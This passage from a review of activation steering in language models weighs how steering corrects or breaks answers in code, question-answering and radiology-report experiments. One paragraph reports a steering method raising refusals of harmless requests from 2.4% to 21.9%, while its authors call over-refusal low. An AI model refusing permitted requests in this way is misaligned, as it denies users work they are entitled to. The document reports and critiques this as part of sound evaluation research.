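| GPT-2 XL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 17.50% → 17.50% | 19.66% → 23.66% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25.41% → 31.66% | 0% → 2.50% | 14.41% → 34.66% | 19.91% → 34.75% |
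| Llama 3 8B | 82.33% → 84.33% | 87.91% → 88.00% | 74.08% → 80.08% | 78.16% → 79.91% |

The largest gain, 20.25 points, still left Pythia wrong on about two thirds of the multiplications. GPT-2 XL started at 0% on both parentheses and addition. Strengthening heads raised its accuracy to about 100% on parentheses but left it at 0% on addition. A model can score zero because unreliable components outweigh a sound mechanism or because it has no sound mechanism to strengthen, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases.

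#### Important heads are not always good heads to strengthen

Rai and colleagues compared their ranking with one based on how much patching each head hurt the right answer. Strengthening the top heads in the patching-based ranking worked about as well as RASteer in the models with over a billion parameters but failed in the smaller ones.

This is partly because patching also finds heads that do intermediate work, such as moving information between earlier tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening RASteer's top ten heads gave about 100% accuracy, but strengthening five of these intermediate heads as well reduced it to 4%. Later components presumably need those heads' outputs to have their usual strength, so a boost that would be harmless at the end of the computation disrupts it in the middle.

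### Restoring types after harmless edits

The next task, type prediction, has many more possible answers. In Python and TypeScript, programmers can label a variable with its type, such as `str` for text or `int` for a whole number, but they don't have to. The model has to fill in a missing label. For example, if `def is_palindrome(s: ___)` is followed by code that reverses `s` and compares it with the original, the answer is `str`.

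Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, created errors deliberately. They took real programs in which a model predicted a type correctly and made random edits that don't change what the program does, such as renaming a variable or type or deleting another type annotation, until the model got the type wrong. In one 70-line program the correct type was `dict`, but after `config` was renamed to `__tmp0`, the model predicted `Repository`, a type it had made up.

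They then recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, for both the original and the edited version of each program. The steering vector is the average difference between the two over hundreds of programs. Adding it to five adjacent layers in the later middle of the network corrected 50–60% of the TypeScript errors, depending on the model, when they allowed every kind of edit, and up to 80% of those caused by renaming types. They tested five models, each on 100 errors in programs not used to make the vector.

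The first version of the paper, by Lucchetti and Guha (2024), has exact figures for a smaller set of models. These are the correction rates for Python programs in StarCoderBase-1B, a code model with a billion parameters:

| Edits that caused the errors | Vector from Python | Vector from TypeScript | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming types | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Deleting type labels | 48% | 38% | 20% |
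| Renaming variables | 24% | 24% | 17% |
| All kinds | 36% | 27% | 16% |

A random vector corrected 16% of the errors overall, so less than half of that 36% would have happened anyway. For renamed variables, a random vector would have produced most of the apparent success. The gap for renamed variables was even smaller in TypeScript, at 29% against 26% for the random vector. A random vector probably works because the researchers stopped editing as soon as the model's answer changed, so the model was still close to answering correctly.

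Lucchetti and Guha argue that Python and TypeScript share a mechanism for predicting types, because a vector from one language works in the other. The evidence is convincing for renamed types, where a Python vector corrected 77% of the TypeScript errors and TypeScript's own vector corrected 75%. With all kinds of edits, though, the Python vector corrected 34% and the TypeScript vector 51%, so part of what the vector encodes seems to be specific to the language.

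Lucchetti and Guha also tried putting two worked examples of the edited programs in the prompt, which almost always corrected fewer errors than steering. The comparison favours steering somewhat, because the vector draws on hundreds of pairs of programs and the steering result is the best from many choices of layer. Fine-tuning did better than prompting. When they trained StarCoderBase-1B on the renamed-type errors in Python, the model matched steering's accuracy within one pass through the data.

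Some of the remaining failures are valid types that are less precise than the programmer's. A model might predict `dict` where the programmer wrote `Config`, for example, and the program still passes the type checker. Steering worked worst on the groups of errors where this was common (correlation −0.69). Steering can restore a valid type, but it doesn't make a vague one more precise.

The main limitation of this experiment is that it could not measure the disruption rate, because it tested only programs the model got wrong. In ordinary use the vector would also affect programs the model gets right, and nobody knows how many of those predictions it would spoil. The original files were also in most of the models' training data, so the models may have remembered some of the types instead of working them out. In that case, steering may partly restore the conditions for remembering.

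### Correcting whole programs

Writing a program involves many more choices than giving a short type label, and all of them have to be right. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features related to whether a program would work. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. They counted a program as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests.

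They selected two kinds of feature from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose the features for predicting errors by how much each feature's strength differed between problems the model went on to solve and problems it failed. They chose the features for steering by how much more often each was active on solved problems. Even the best steering feature separated the two groups poorly, since it was active only 22 percentage points more often on solved problems.

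Adding this feature's direction at layer 16 corrected 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. One corrected program was supposed to count the characters in a string. The original version returned zero for every character, and the steered version contained a working loop.

The unsteered model solved 29.9% of the problems, so its error share was e = 0.701. The net gain is

0.701 × 4.04 − 0.299 × 14.66 = 2.83 − 4.38 = −1.55 points

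The percentages match 11 corrections among 272 wrong programs and 17 disruptions among 116 right ones. With so few changes, a difference of six could easily be chance, so these results don't show that steering makes this model worse, but there is also no sign that it makes the model better. At these rates, corrections would equal disruptions only for a model that failed 78% of the problems. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B fails 61.6%, which is further from that point than this model is.

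Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that corrected the most programs, without counting the ones it broke, which may have contributed to the damage. Weaker steering might have given a better balance of corrected to broken programs, although it would presumably have corrected even fewer.

It also isn't clear that the feature represents correctness. Removing its direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the previously correct programs, against 19.0% for a control feature. The model then tended to produce comments or nothing instead of faulty code. The feature also most strongly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks. These results would make sense if the feature had more to do with starting to write code than with writing it correctly.

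### Steering only when an error is predicted

Constant steering breaks correct programs, so Tahimic and Cheng propose steering only when the error-predicting feature indicates that the program will be wrong. They did not test this, but their figures for the detector give a fairly good idea of how it would perform.

The detector's F1 score is 0.821, with a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. This is slightly below the score for flagging every program as wrong. Because 70.1% of the programs are wrong, flagging them all would give a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random wrong program a higher score than a random right one, is about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing.

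The same problem affects the claim that the model represents errors better than correctness. The best feature for predicting correct programs had an F1 of 0.504, but correct programs are rarer than incorrect ones, so labelling every program correct would score 0.460. Measured against this kind of baseline, the feature for correct programs did better than the feature for incorrect ones, and the two had similar AUROCs.

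For selective steering, let r be the share of wrong programs that the detector flags and q the share of right ones. If steering works equally well on flagged and unflagged programs, then

net gain = e·r·c − (1 − e)·q·b

With their threshold, the detector flags 98.5% of the wrong programs and about 97% of the right ones, as calculated from its precision. Steering only the flagged programs would have a net effect of about −1.5 points, almost the same as steering every time. To break even, the detector would have to flag right programs less than 65% as often as wrong ones. Even a perfect detector would bring the gain to only 2.8 points, because steering corrects so few of the errors.

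*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) also tested selective steering, using 300 medical questions. Constant steering corrected 39 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy by 8 percentage points. The best versions of selective steering, which steered only at tokens where a probe indicated a likely error, avoided this loss but did not reliably improve accuracy. The probe had been trained on the last token of each text and was badly calibrated on other tokens, so it indicated a likely error at 93% of tokens. With a stricter threshold, steering was still applied at 61% of tokens.

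*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) sets a useful standard for such a detector, though it does so for steering that makes a model say "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong. Selective steering should keep at least 80% of the benefit of constant steering and cause at most half of the harm. The code detector would easily meet the first requirement but fail the second, because nearly all of the harm would remain.

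### Making code secure without breaking it

The fourth experiment also involves whole programs, but its results are much better. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from writing code with security weaknesses. They studied five types:

- Path traversal, where a user can reach files outside the intended folder.
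- Cross-site scripting, where one visitor's text runs as code in another visitor's browser.
- Code injection, where the program runs a user's input as code.
- Improper certificate validation, where the program doesn't properly check a server's identity.
- Unsafe deserialization, where loading saved data can run hidden commands.

A program called CodeQL checked each piece of code for the relevant weakness, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the code did its job. Both checks matter because code that does nothing useful may also have no weaknesses. GPT-4.1's judgments matched a human's on 467 of 500 samples.

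#### Where the information is and what drives the output

Yan and Yao ranked attention heads in two ways, using thousands of pairs of safe and vulnerable programs. The first ranking used probes to measure how well a simple classifier could distinguish safe code from vulnerable code using one head's output. The second ranking was causal, and measured how much setting a head's output to zero changed the model's preference for the safe program over the vulnerable one.

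The two rankings were almost uncorrelated for every weakness (between −0.07 and 0.02), and the head with the largest causal effect was never among the top 60 by probe accuracy. A head can carry information about security that the rest of the model doesn't use to generate its output. The experiment measured causal effects only for the 256 heads with the best probes, out of 1,024, so it could have missed a correlation across the full range, as well as some important heads.

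They then added a safety direction, the average difference between safe and vulnerable code, to the top heads in each ranking. For all five vulnerability types, steering the causally ranked heads left fewer vulnerabilities than steering the probe-ranked heads. For certificate validation, however, both raised the rate above the original model's 5.9%. Steering the causally ranked heads reduced the cross-site scripting rate from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering the probe-ranked heads reduced it only to 52.9%. But steering the causally ranked heads often damaged the code. For code injection, the share of programs that worked fell from 25.5% to 9.8%.

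#### Adding a second direction

Their solution, DuoSteer, uses a correctness direction alongside the safety direction. They computed it from pairs in which both programs are safe but only one works, so that it wouldn't repeat the safety direction. Each direction has its own strength and its own heads, chosen for their causal effect. A single direction, computed by contrasting programs that were both safe and correct with programs that were neither, gave worse results on all five types.

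The table gives the percentage of programs with the weakness, followed by the percentage that work. The prompting baseline adds a list of pitfalls for the relevant weakness to the prompt. The fine-tuning baseline is the model trained on up to 5,000 safe and correct programs covering all five types.

| Weakness | Original model | Prompting | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 | 30.0 / 61.4 |
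| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 | 3.9 / 82.3 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 47.1 / 2.0 | 37.2 / 27.5 |
| Certificate validation | 5.9 / 41.2 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 19.6 / 51.0 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 45.1 | 0.0 / 94.1 |

On average, DuoSteer lowered the vulnerability rate by 26.1 points. (The figure in the paper's abstract is 26.9, apparently because it counts the rise of 1.9 points in certificate validation as a fall.) Prompting lowered the rate nearly as much, by 25.0 points, but it also lowered the code's average functional correctness by 17.6 points, whereas DuoSteer raised it by 7.5. Fine-tuning did poorly on both measures and made two of the weaknesses more common.

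The comparison with fine-tuning somewhat favors DuoSteer, because Yan and Yao set its heads and strengths separately for each of the five weaknesses but fine-tuned one model for all of them. In ordinary use, someone would have to know which weakness to guard against before steering. The prompting baseline has the same advantage, since its hints were also specific to the weakness.

They also chose the settings in the table using results on the test questions, which usually makes a method look better than it is. To check this, they chose settings on separate data and multiplied the share of working programs by the share without the weakness to get a single score. The gains for unsafe deserialization and cross-site scripting barely changed. The gain for certificate validation fell from 17.2 points to 11.0, and the gain for code injection fell from 4.7 to 0.9. Results for path traversal were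 worse than the original model's with both ways of choosing settings.

Each weakness had only 51 to 70 test questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The gains for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization are far too large to be chance, but those for path traversal and code injection could be chance. The best result, a gain of 73.3 points for unsafe deserialization, came when the model always took the top token. With the usual random sampling, the gain was 29.9 points.

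Unit test results, available for three types of weakness, mostly match GPT-4.1's judgments. The share of programs that passed rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for unsafe deserialization and from 43.1% to 51.0% for code injection. It fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting, which DuoSteer nearly eliminated. On a second model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the combined score rose by 4.7 to 20.1 points across all five types, but only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly more than chance.

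Yan and Yao report that random directions and randomly chosen heads did not reduce vulnerabilities, but they give no figures for these controls.

### Why some repairs worked much better than others

The size of the answer set explains some of the difference. Choosing between four tokens or filling in a type leaves few ways for steering in the right direction to go wrong, whereas a program can fail at any line. DuoSteer's results can still fit this explanation because a security weakness often comes down to one function call. In 71% of the training pairs for unsafe deserialization, the safe program replaced a dangerous function with a safe one, and steering helped most on this weakness. For path traversal, 64% of the pairs had no single kind of fix, and steering didn't help. Code injection fits less well, because 58% of its pairs were replacements but the gain was small. Yan and Yao suggest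 that those replacements involved a wider variety of functions. With only five weaknesses, this pattern is plausible but not established.

Whether the model can already do the task also matters. Lucchetti and Guha ensured this by starting from programs the model had labelled correctly, and CodeLlama had a head that was almost always right about parentheses. By contrast, there is no evidence that Gemma-2-2B could have solved the 272 problems it failed. One could check by sampling many programs for each failed problem and seeing whether any pass. If steering mostly corrected problems the model sometimes solves anyway, the low correction rate would reflect the model's ability more than the effectiveness of steering. But RASteer's failure in GPT-2 Small shows that an existing mechanism is not enough by itself.

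The evidence on how to choose components is mixed. Tahimic and Cheng chose their steering feature by when it was active, without first testing its effect, and got the weakest results. But they also had a harder task and a smaller model, so their choice of feature may not be the cause. Only Yan and Yao compared causal and probe-based selection on the same task. Causal selection left fewer vulnerabilities, but with the safety direction alone, probe-ranked heads had a better combined score on three of the five types because they damaged the code less. In the parentheses experiment, ranking heads by patching did worse than ranking them by what they add directly to the final scores.

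Zeroing or patching a head measures the effect of removing its normal contribution, which can differ greatly from the effect of strengthening it, as it did in GPT-2 Medium. Causal rankings are therefore a good way to find candidate heads, but it is safer to choose among them by trying the intended change on separate examples and counting both the answers it corrects and the answers it breaks.

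## Controlled experiments on questions, reasoning and medical image reports

The best repairs in the code experiments worked on models that already had most of what the task required. A model can likewise store two facts and still fail a question that combines them, because it doesn't retrieve the first fact in time to use it. Early experiments supplied the missing step or tried to get the model to perform it. More recent studies look for general internal signs that an answer is right or wrong, and test them on thousands of questions.

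### Supplying or releasing a missing step

GPT-2 can complete a sentence about where the Great Barrier Reef is, but struggles when the prompt says "the largest coral reef system in the world" instead. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, suspected that the model fails to work out which reef the prompt describes. They took the words "The Great Barrier Reef", added up the directions that the model uses to score those tokens as outputs, and added the result to one layer's attention output:

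new attention output = attention output + τ · (sum of the tokens' directions)

With a suitable strength τ, this raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%. The largest increase they report is 424%.

Such increases can leave the answer unchanged. On 1,000 prompts generated from a database, GPT-2 Small gave the right next word an average probability of 0.00086, so even a fivefold increase would leave it below 0.005. The model did no better on prompts that named the subject (0.0007), which suggests that it hadn't learned these facts. The hypothesis fits the 106 handwritten prompts better, because the right word had an average probability of 0.157 when the prompt named the subject and 0.087 when the prompt only described it.

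As a control, Sakarvadia and colleagues injected common words instead of the relevant name. Injecting words from most parts of speech lowered the right word's probability on average, and never helped as much as injecting the relevant name. The content of the injection therefore matters, although they had chosen the layer and strength to suit the relevant names on the same prompts. In practice, someone has to know the missing step for each question, and could just as well write it into the prompt.

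Back-patching avoids this by using results the model has already computed. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that a model sometimes identifies the intermediate subject so late that the remaining layers can't look up the second fact. The researchers copied activations from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model compute the rest again. In up to 66% of the cases the model had got wrong, at least one copy produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on the correction rate, because finding the copy that works requires trying many pairs of layers and already knowing the answer.

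Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, found a vector that makes a model write out its steps. They gave Qwen-1.8B problems such as (5 + 6) × (2 + 7), after an example that stated only the final answer. They trained 32 vectors on a single prompt, each to change a later layer's activations as much as possible for its size. The training never used the right answer. Seven of the vectors made the model write out its steps, and one of these seven raised accuracy on problems with other numbers from 11% to 63%.

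The vector seems to have changed the model's approach more than its ability to calculate. The starting score was low partly because the example made the model more likely to answer at once. The scoring was also lenient, because an answer counted as correct if the right product appeared in one of three set phrases anywhere in the text. On the training prompt, the steered model first answered 80 and then worked its way to 99. Still, a vector specific to one pair of arithmetic problems would not have helped with the others.

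### Amplifying features that go with right answers

In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025) look for useful features automatically. They run a model on up to 4,000 training questions and record the strength of every SAE feature while the model generates its answers. They then correlate each feature's strength with whether the answer was right. In the main version of the method, they take the feature with the highest positive correlation in each layer and add its direction to the residual stream at every generated token. They set the amount added to the feature's average strength on correct answers, so it needs no tuning.

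The table gives accuracy in percent for Gemma-2-2B. The ± figures are standard deviations over five random seeds (three for GSM8K), which change the examples used to select features.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 52.2 | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 55.8 ± 0.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 30.4 | 30.9 ± 0.2 | 35.3 ± 2.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 ± 0.1 | not tested |
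| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 54.4 | 40.3 ± 24.4 | 47.0 ± 0.3 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.1 ± 0.8 | not tested |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 75.4 | 76.5 ± 0.2 | not tested |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | not tested |
| XSTest (telling harmful from harmless) | 86.4 | 87.0 ± 1.5 | not tested |

The table shows the improvement on HarmBench but not the accompanying rise in refusals of harmless requests. In a test with one seed, steering at normal strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46.4% to 60.4% and of harmless ones from 2.4% to 21.9%. Cho and colleagues nevertheless describe over-refusal as low.

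Steering lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the only benchmark that required long chains of reasoning. Keeping only the features that helped on separate validation questions reduced the loss, but accuracy still fell to 53.1%. Cho and colleagues suggest that different steps of a solution need different steering, whereas their method adds the same vectors throughout.

#### Side effects compared with fine-tuning

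Cho and colleagues measure side effects as the share of changed answers that got worse:

side-effect ratio = answers broken / (answers corrected + answers broken)

A ratio below 0.5 means that accuracy rose. On the three benchmarks where they also fine-tuned the model, the counts were:

| Benchmark | Steering: corrected / broken | Ratio | Fine-tuning: corrected / broken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
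| MMLU | 697 / 182 | 0.21 | 1,616 / 1,108 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 51 / 40 | 0.44 | 418 / 357 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 42 / 326 | 0.74 | 116 / 213 | 0.65 |

The MMLU test set has about 14,000 questions, so steering had a correction rate of roughly 10% and a disruption rate of 2.5%, compared with about 24% and 15% for fine-tuning. The two methods reached almost the same accuracy, but steering changed far fewer answers, which is an advantage for anyone who relies on the answers that were already right. This advantage nearly vanished on MMLU-Pro, where fine-tuning also gained much more accuracy. On GSM8K, this version of steering had a worse ratio of corrections to disruptions than fine-tuning.

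#### Knowledge or format?

The gain on MMLU may have little to do with knowledge. The unsteered model sometimes replied with something other than A, B, C or D, which counts as wrong. When Cho and colleagues forced it to choose one of the four letters, it scored 55.4%, while the steered model averaged 55.5% over the five seeds.

MMLU-Pro shows the same pattern. Steering raised accuracy by 3.6 points, from 14.0% to 17.6%, when the model could reply with anything. When the model had to choose one of the options, accuracy started at 30.3% and steering added only 0.7 points.

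Cho and colleagues argue that the gains do reflect knowledge, because steering worked almost as well after they removed every feature whose description concerned punctuation, code or formatting. Steering with the remaining features, which had descriptions such as medicine or chemistry, kept 89% of the full gain. But the resulting MMLU score, 55.1%, was slightly lower than the model's score when it was forced to pick a letter. A feature described as medical can still make the model more likely to reply with a letter, so its description isn't enough to show what it contributed.

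Results from other models also support the simpler explanation. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised MMLU accuracy from 61.4% to 61.7%, correcting 299 answers and breaking 264. If each changed answer were equally likely to get better or worse, a difference of at least 35 in either direction would occur more than one time in ten. On MMLU-Pro, however, steering the same model corrected 100 answers and broke 45, so the method sometimes adds some benefit.

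Steering with randomly chosen features reduced MMLU accuracy to 6.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model stopped producing valid answer letters. Shuffling the labels of right and wrong answers before selecting features gave 6.2%, which is odd because the edit was so small, with only one layer having a feature above the selection threshold. These controls show that a bad choice of features can ruin the output, but a better comparison would use random features that leave the model able to answer.

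### Reading correctness from activations

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use a probe instead of individual features. For each option in a multiple-choice question, they run the model on the question followed by that option, and average the residual stream at one layer over the option's tokens. The probe is a small network that takes in this average and predicts how much the model's probability for the option should change:

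target = 1 − p for the right option, and −p for a wrong one

They regularise the probe by penalising large weights and large predictions during training. This makes the probe less likely to rely heavily on a few activations that happened to predict the answer in the training data.

Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second option is right. If the probe predicts corrections of −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0, the new probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and the answer changes from wrong to right. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but CORAL reads the activations without changing them and then adjusts the output. Its success therefore shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but not that changing them would correct the answer.

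The table shows accuracy before and after the correction. The probes were trained on separate questions from the first three benchmarks. The other four test whether a probe trained on CommonsenseQA and RACE transfers to new benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3 → 64.2 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 50.8 → 54.0 |
| RACE (reading) | 61.4 → 74.9 | 58.4 → 71.0 | 55.7 → 73.1 |
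| CommonsenseQA | 73.7 → 74.4 | 84.7 → 85.0 | 70.5 → 72.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 61.9 → 73.5 | 64.3 → 74.4 | 54.2 → 63.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 81.2 → 82.4 | 77.6 → 81.4 | 76.4 → 82.0 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 50.4 → 63.2 | 49.8 → 65.4 | 48.0 → 62.8 |
| Math-MC | 44.9 → 45.7 | 56.8 → 58.0 | 40.0 → 43.7 |

Miao and colleagues report average improvements of 10% on the first three benchmarks and 14% on the other four. These are relative figures, equivalent to about 5.9 and 7.6 percentage points. Most of the first average comes from RACE, where the mean gain was 14.5 points, compared with 1.6 points on MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

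The probe also improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MMLU, Mistral's calibration error fell from 18.5% to 3.3%. On the four transfer benchmarks, calibration error fell by about half on average, though unevenly. For Mistral, it fell from 32.9% to 3.1% on HellaSwag but only from 11.4% to 10.7% on OpenBookQA.

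The transfer results are good evidence that the probe didn't just memorise features of its training questions. But the probe may still have learned something other than whether an answer is true. The model's raw probability for an option can depend on how long or how common its wording is, and a probe trained on thousands of labelled questions could learn to correct for that. Training a similar probe on only the original probabilities and each option's length would show how much the activations add to these.

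#### What the single-feature tests showed

Miao and colleagues also trained SAEs and chose 300 features that were often active or correlated with correctness. Ablating them one at a time changed the calibration error by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Combining the best 50 to 300 features didn't help either. For example, steering with the top 128 lowered accuracy by 0.12 points. When they tried CorrSteer on DeepSeek-7B, the model's MMLU accuracy stayed at the baseline of about 51%.

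They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many features, none of which matters much alone. The ablations support this. However, the comparison with CORAL is uneven, because the SAE methods had to change the model's computation while the probe could adjust the answer directly. It would be fairer to train a probe on the SAE features and let it adjust the probabilities in the same way. If that worked, the problem would lie in steering with the features, not in what they represent.

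### Do features that predict errors cause them?

Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, using two small Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on eight multiple-choice datasets. For each question they recorded the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. The model is wrong when the margin is negative, so a successful repair has to make it positive.

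A classifier trained on SAE features at the end of the prompt predicted errors moderately well, with an AUROC of about 0.72, where guessing would score 0.5. But a feature can predict errors for uninteresting reasons. For instance, it might be active when the right answer is C, and the model might be bad at choosing C.

To remove such features, Nourbakhsh and colleagues presented each question in three formats and with the options in several orders. They rejected features that depended strongly on the format, the letter of the right answer, the order of the options or the topic. Of 81,304 candidates, 2,205 passed this and other filters. They kept 55 of the best 300, mostly those whose directions consistently favoured either the right answer or its strongest rival.

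They then changed one feature at a time on test questions where it was especially active. They set it to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one of three amounts. The table combines the changes made to the question tokens and the option tokens.

| | Selected features | Random active features |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |
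| Wrong answers corrected | 35 (0.189%) | 8 (0.058%) |
| Right answers broken | 36 (about 0.16%) | 13 (about 0.09%) |

The selected features corrected errors about three times as often as random ones, a difference that chance would not readily explain. But they introduced slightly more errors than they corrected. At the last token of the prompt, they had less effect on the margin than random features, and they corrected 2 errors while introducing 9. Changing the order of the options or the format of the prompt could also reverse the direction of the effect.

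The low correction rate has a simple arithmetical explanation. The 1-billion-parameter model got 56% of its test cases wrong, and in 52% of all cases it was wrong while giving a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.7. The right answer then has a probability of at most 0.3, so

margin ≤ ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85

More than nine in ten errors were therefore at least 0.85 away from being corrected, but interventions moved the margin by an average of 0.19, often in the wrong direction. The larger model's errors were just as confident. No single feature of this kind could have corrected many of these errors, even if it had contributed to them. The experiment doesn't rule out correcting them with a combination of features.

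Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted another method, HalluSAE. Its features had a larger effect, moving the margin by 1.76 on average, but they corrected 5 answers and broke 9. Of the features the method used, 95.5% had failed the check for dependence on format and topic. Researchers have found a similar gap between detecting an error and correcting it in trials on clinical triage and on overthinking.

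### Boosting and suppressing features in medical reports

A chest X-ray report can be wrong in several ways at once, so a repair may reduce one kind of error while adding another. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) studied RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write such reports from images. Another language model compared each report with a radiologist's and counted false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities.

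They selected features by their effects, in two stages. In each of four layers, they first kept about 500 features whose average strength differed most between reports with many errors and reports with few. They then set each of these features to zero while the model wrote 100 validation reports, and recorded how the number of errors of each type changed. They listed a feature for suppression if errors fell and for boosting if errors rose.

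The final edit sets the suppressed features to zero and doubles the boosted ones, then applies only a fraction of the resulting change. For RadVLM the fraction was 0.2, so the edit weakened the suppressed features by a fifth and strengthened the boosted ones by a fifth. The fraction ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 across models, and larger fractions than the one chosen for each model made its reports incoherent.

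One feature can affect two kinds of error in opposite ways. Zeroing feature 1925 in layer 16 of RadVLM increased missing findings by 0.37 per report but reduced wrong locations by 0.08, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ranked the features separately for each error type before combining the lists.

#### Higher scores with more errors

They tested the edit on 3,314 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays. The main score, GREEN, rose from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. A composite of GREEN and three other measures rose by 1.7, 2.4 and 4.2 points, respectively.

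Yet RadVLM made more errors after steering than before:

| Error | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| All significant errors, including comparisons | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score can rise despite this because of how it treats missing findings:

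GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + errors)

A report with two matched findings and four errors, three of them missing findings, scores 2/6, or 33%. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has three matched findings and five errors, and it scores 3/8, or 38%. The score rises because the recovered finding both adds a match and removes an error, while each false finding only adds an error.

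Whether the steered reports are better therefore depends on how harmful it is to miss a finding compared with inventing one. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that most of the new false findings are repeated stock phrases in more complete reports, and that other measures improved too. But in one of their examples, the original report correctly described a normal study with a catheter in place, and the steered report wrongly added fluid around the lung and a partly collapsed lung.

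The results were more convincing on IU-Xray, a separate collection from Indiana University, with the same RadVLM features and settings. GREEN rose from 49.7% to 53.6%, and total errors fell from 9,565 to 8,852. False findings still increased, by 223, but missing findings fell by 850.

#### Why boosts looked alike across models

Feature numbers have no shared meaning between models, so Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared the features' effects instead. They worked out which of the four error types the top features on each list mainly influenced, then measured how much these profiles overlapped between models. The overlap was 0.65 to 0.75 for boosted features and 0.41 to 0.58 for suppressed ones, where 1 means identical profiles.

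They attribute the difference to what the features respond to. In RadVLM, boosted features were active on careful reporting habits, such as going through the lungs, heart and bones in order or stating that there is no collapsed lung. Any model trained on radiology reports is likely to learn these habits. Suppressed features were often active on fixed phrases that the model completes regardless of the image, and these phrases may differ between models.

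This is plausible, but the selection method could produce a similar pattern by itself. Suppose zeroing an irrelevant feature adds or removes one missing finding in a quarter of reports. The average effect over 100 reports would then have a standard error of 0.05, and the most extreme average among 500 irrelevant features would be about 0.15 by chance. In layer 16, the strongest suppressed features had effects of 0.09 to 0.16, whereas the strongest boosted features for missing and false findings had effects of 0.37 and 0.30. If many of the suppressed features were selected by chance, their profiles would differ between models even if the models had the same faults.

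The boosted features may also look alike because most changes do damage, which would give features from different models similar profiles even if they shared no mechanism. In layer 24, 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings when zeroed. Comparing the profiles of random features from each model in the same way would test this directly. Nobody moved a feature from one model to another, so "generalised" here means that the boosts had similar kinds of effect.

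### Noise, held-out data and random controls

Sampling adds noise to these results in two ways. A different set of test questions would give a slightly different score. Selecting features or training a probe also depends on a sample, so repeating the whole procedure with new data could produce a different repair.

Only Cho and colleagues measure the second kind, variation between seeds, across most of their results. Their gains on MMLU and unambiguous BBQ are about five times the standard deviation, so they are dependable even if the MMLU gain has a mundane cause. The gain on XSTest is smaller than one standard deviation. The gain on HarmBench is large but varies widely, because they had only 108 examples for selecting features. The loss on GSM8K averages 14 points with a spread of 24, so some choices of features caused severe losses while others did little harm.

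For CORAL, the sampling error on 2,800 MMLU questions is about 0.8 points for Qwen, so Qwen's gain of 1.0 points could be chance, but the gains of 10 points or more on RACE and OpenBookQA are too large to be explained by sampling error. In the medical study, a statistical test that resampled the test reports indicated that the GREEN gains for all three models were very unlikely to be due to chance. That test doesn't measure how the gains would vary if a different 100 reports had been used to determine the features.

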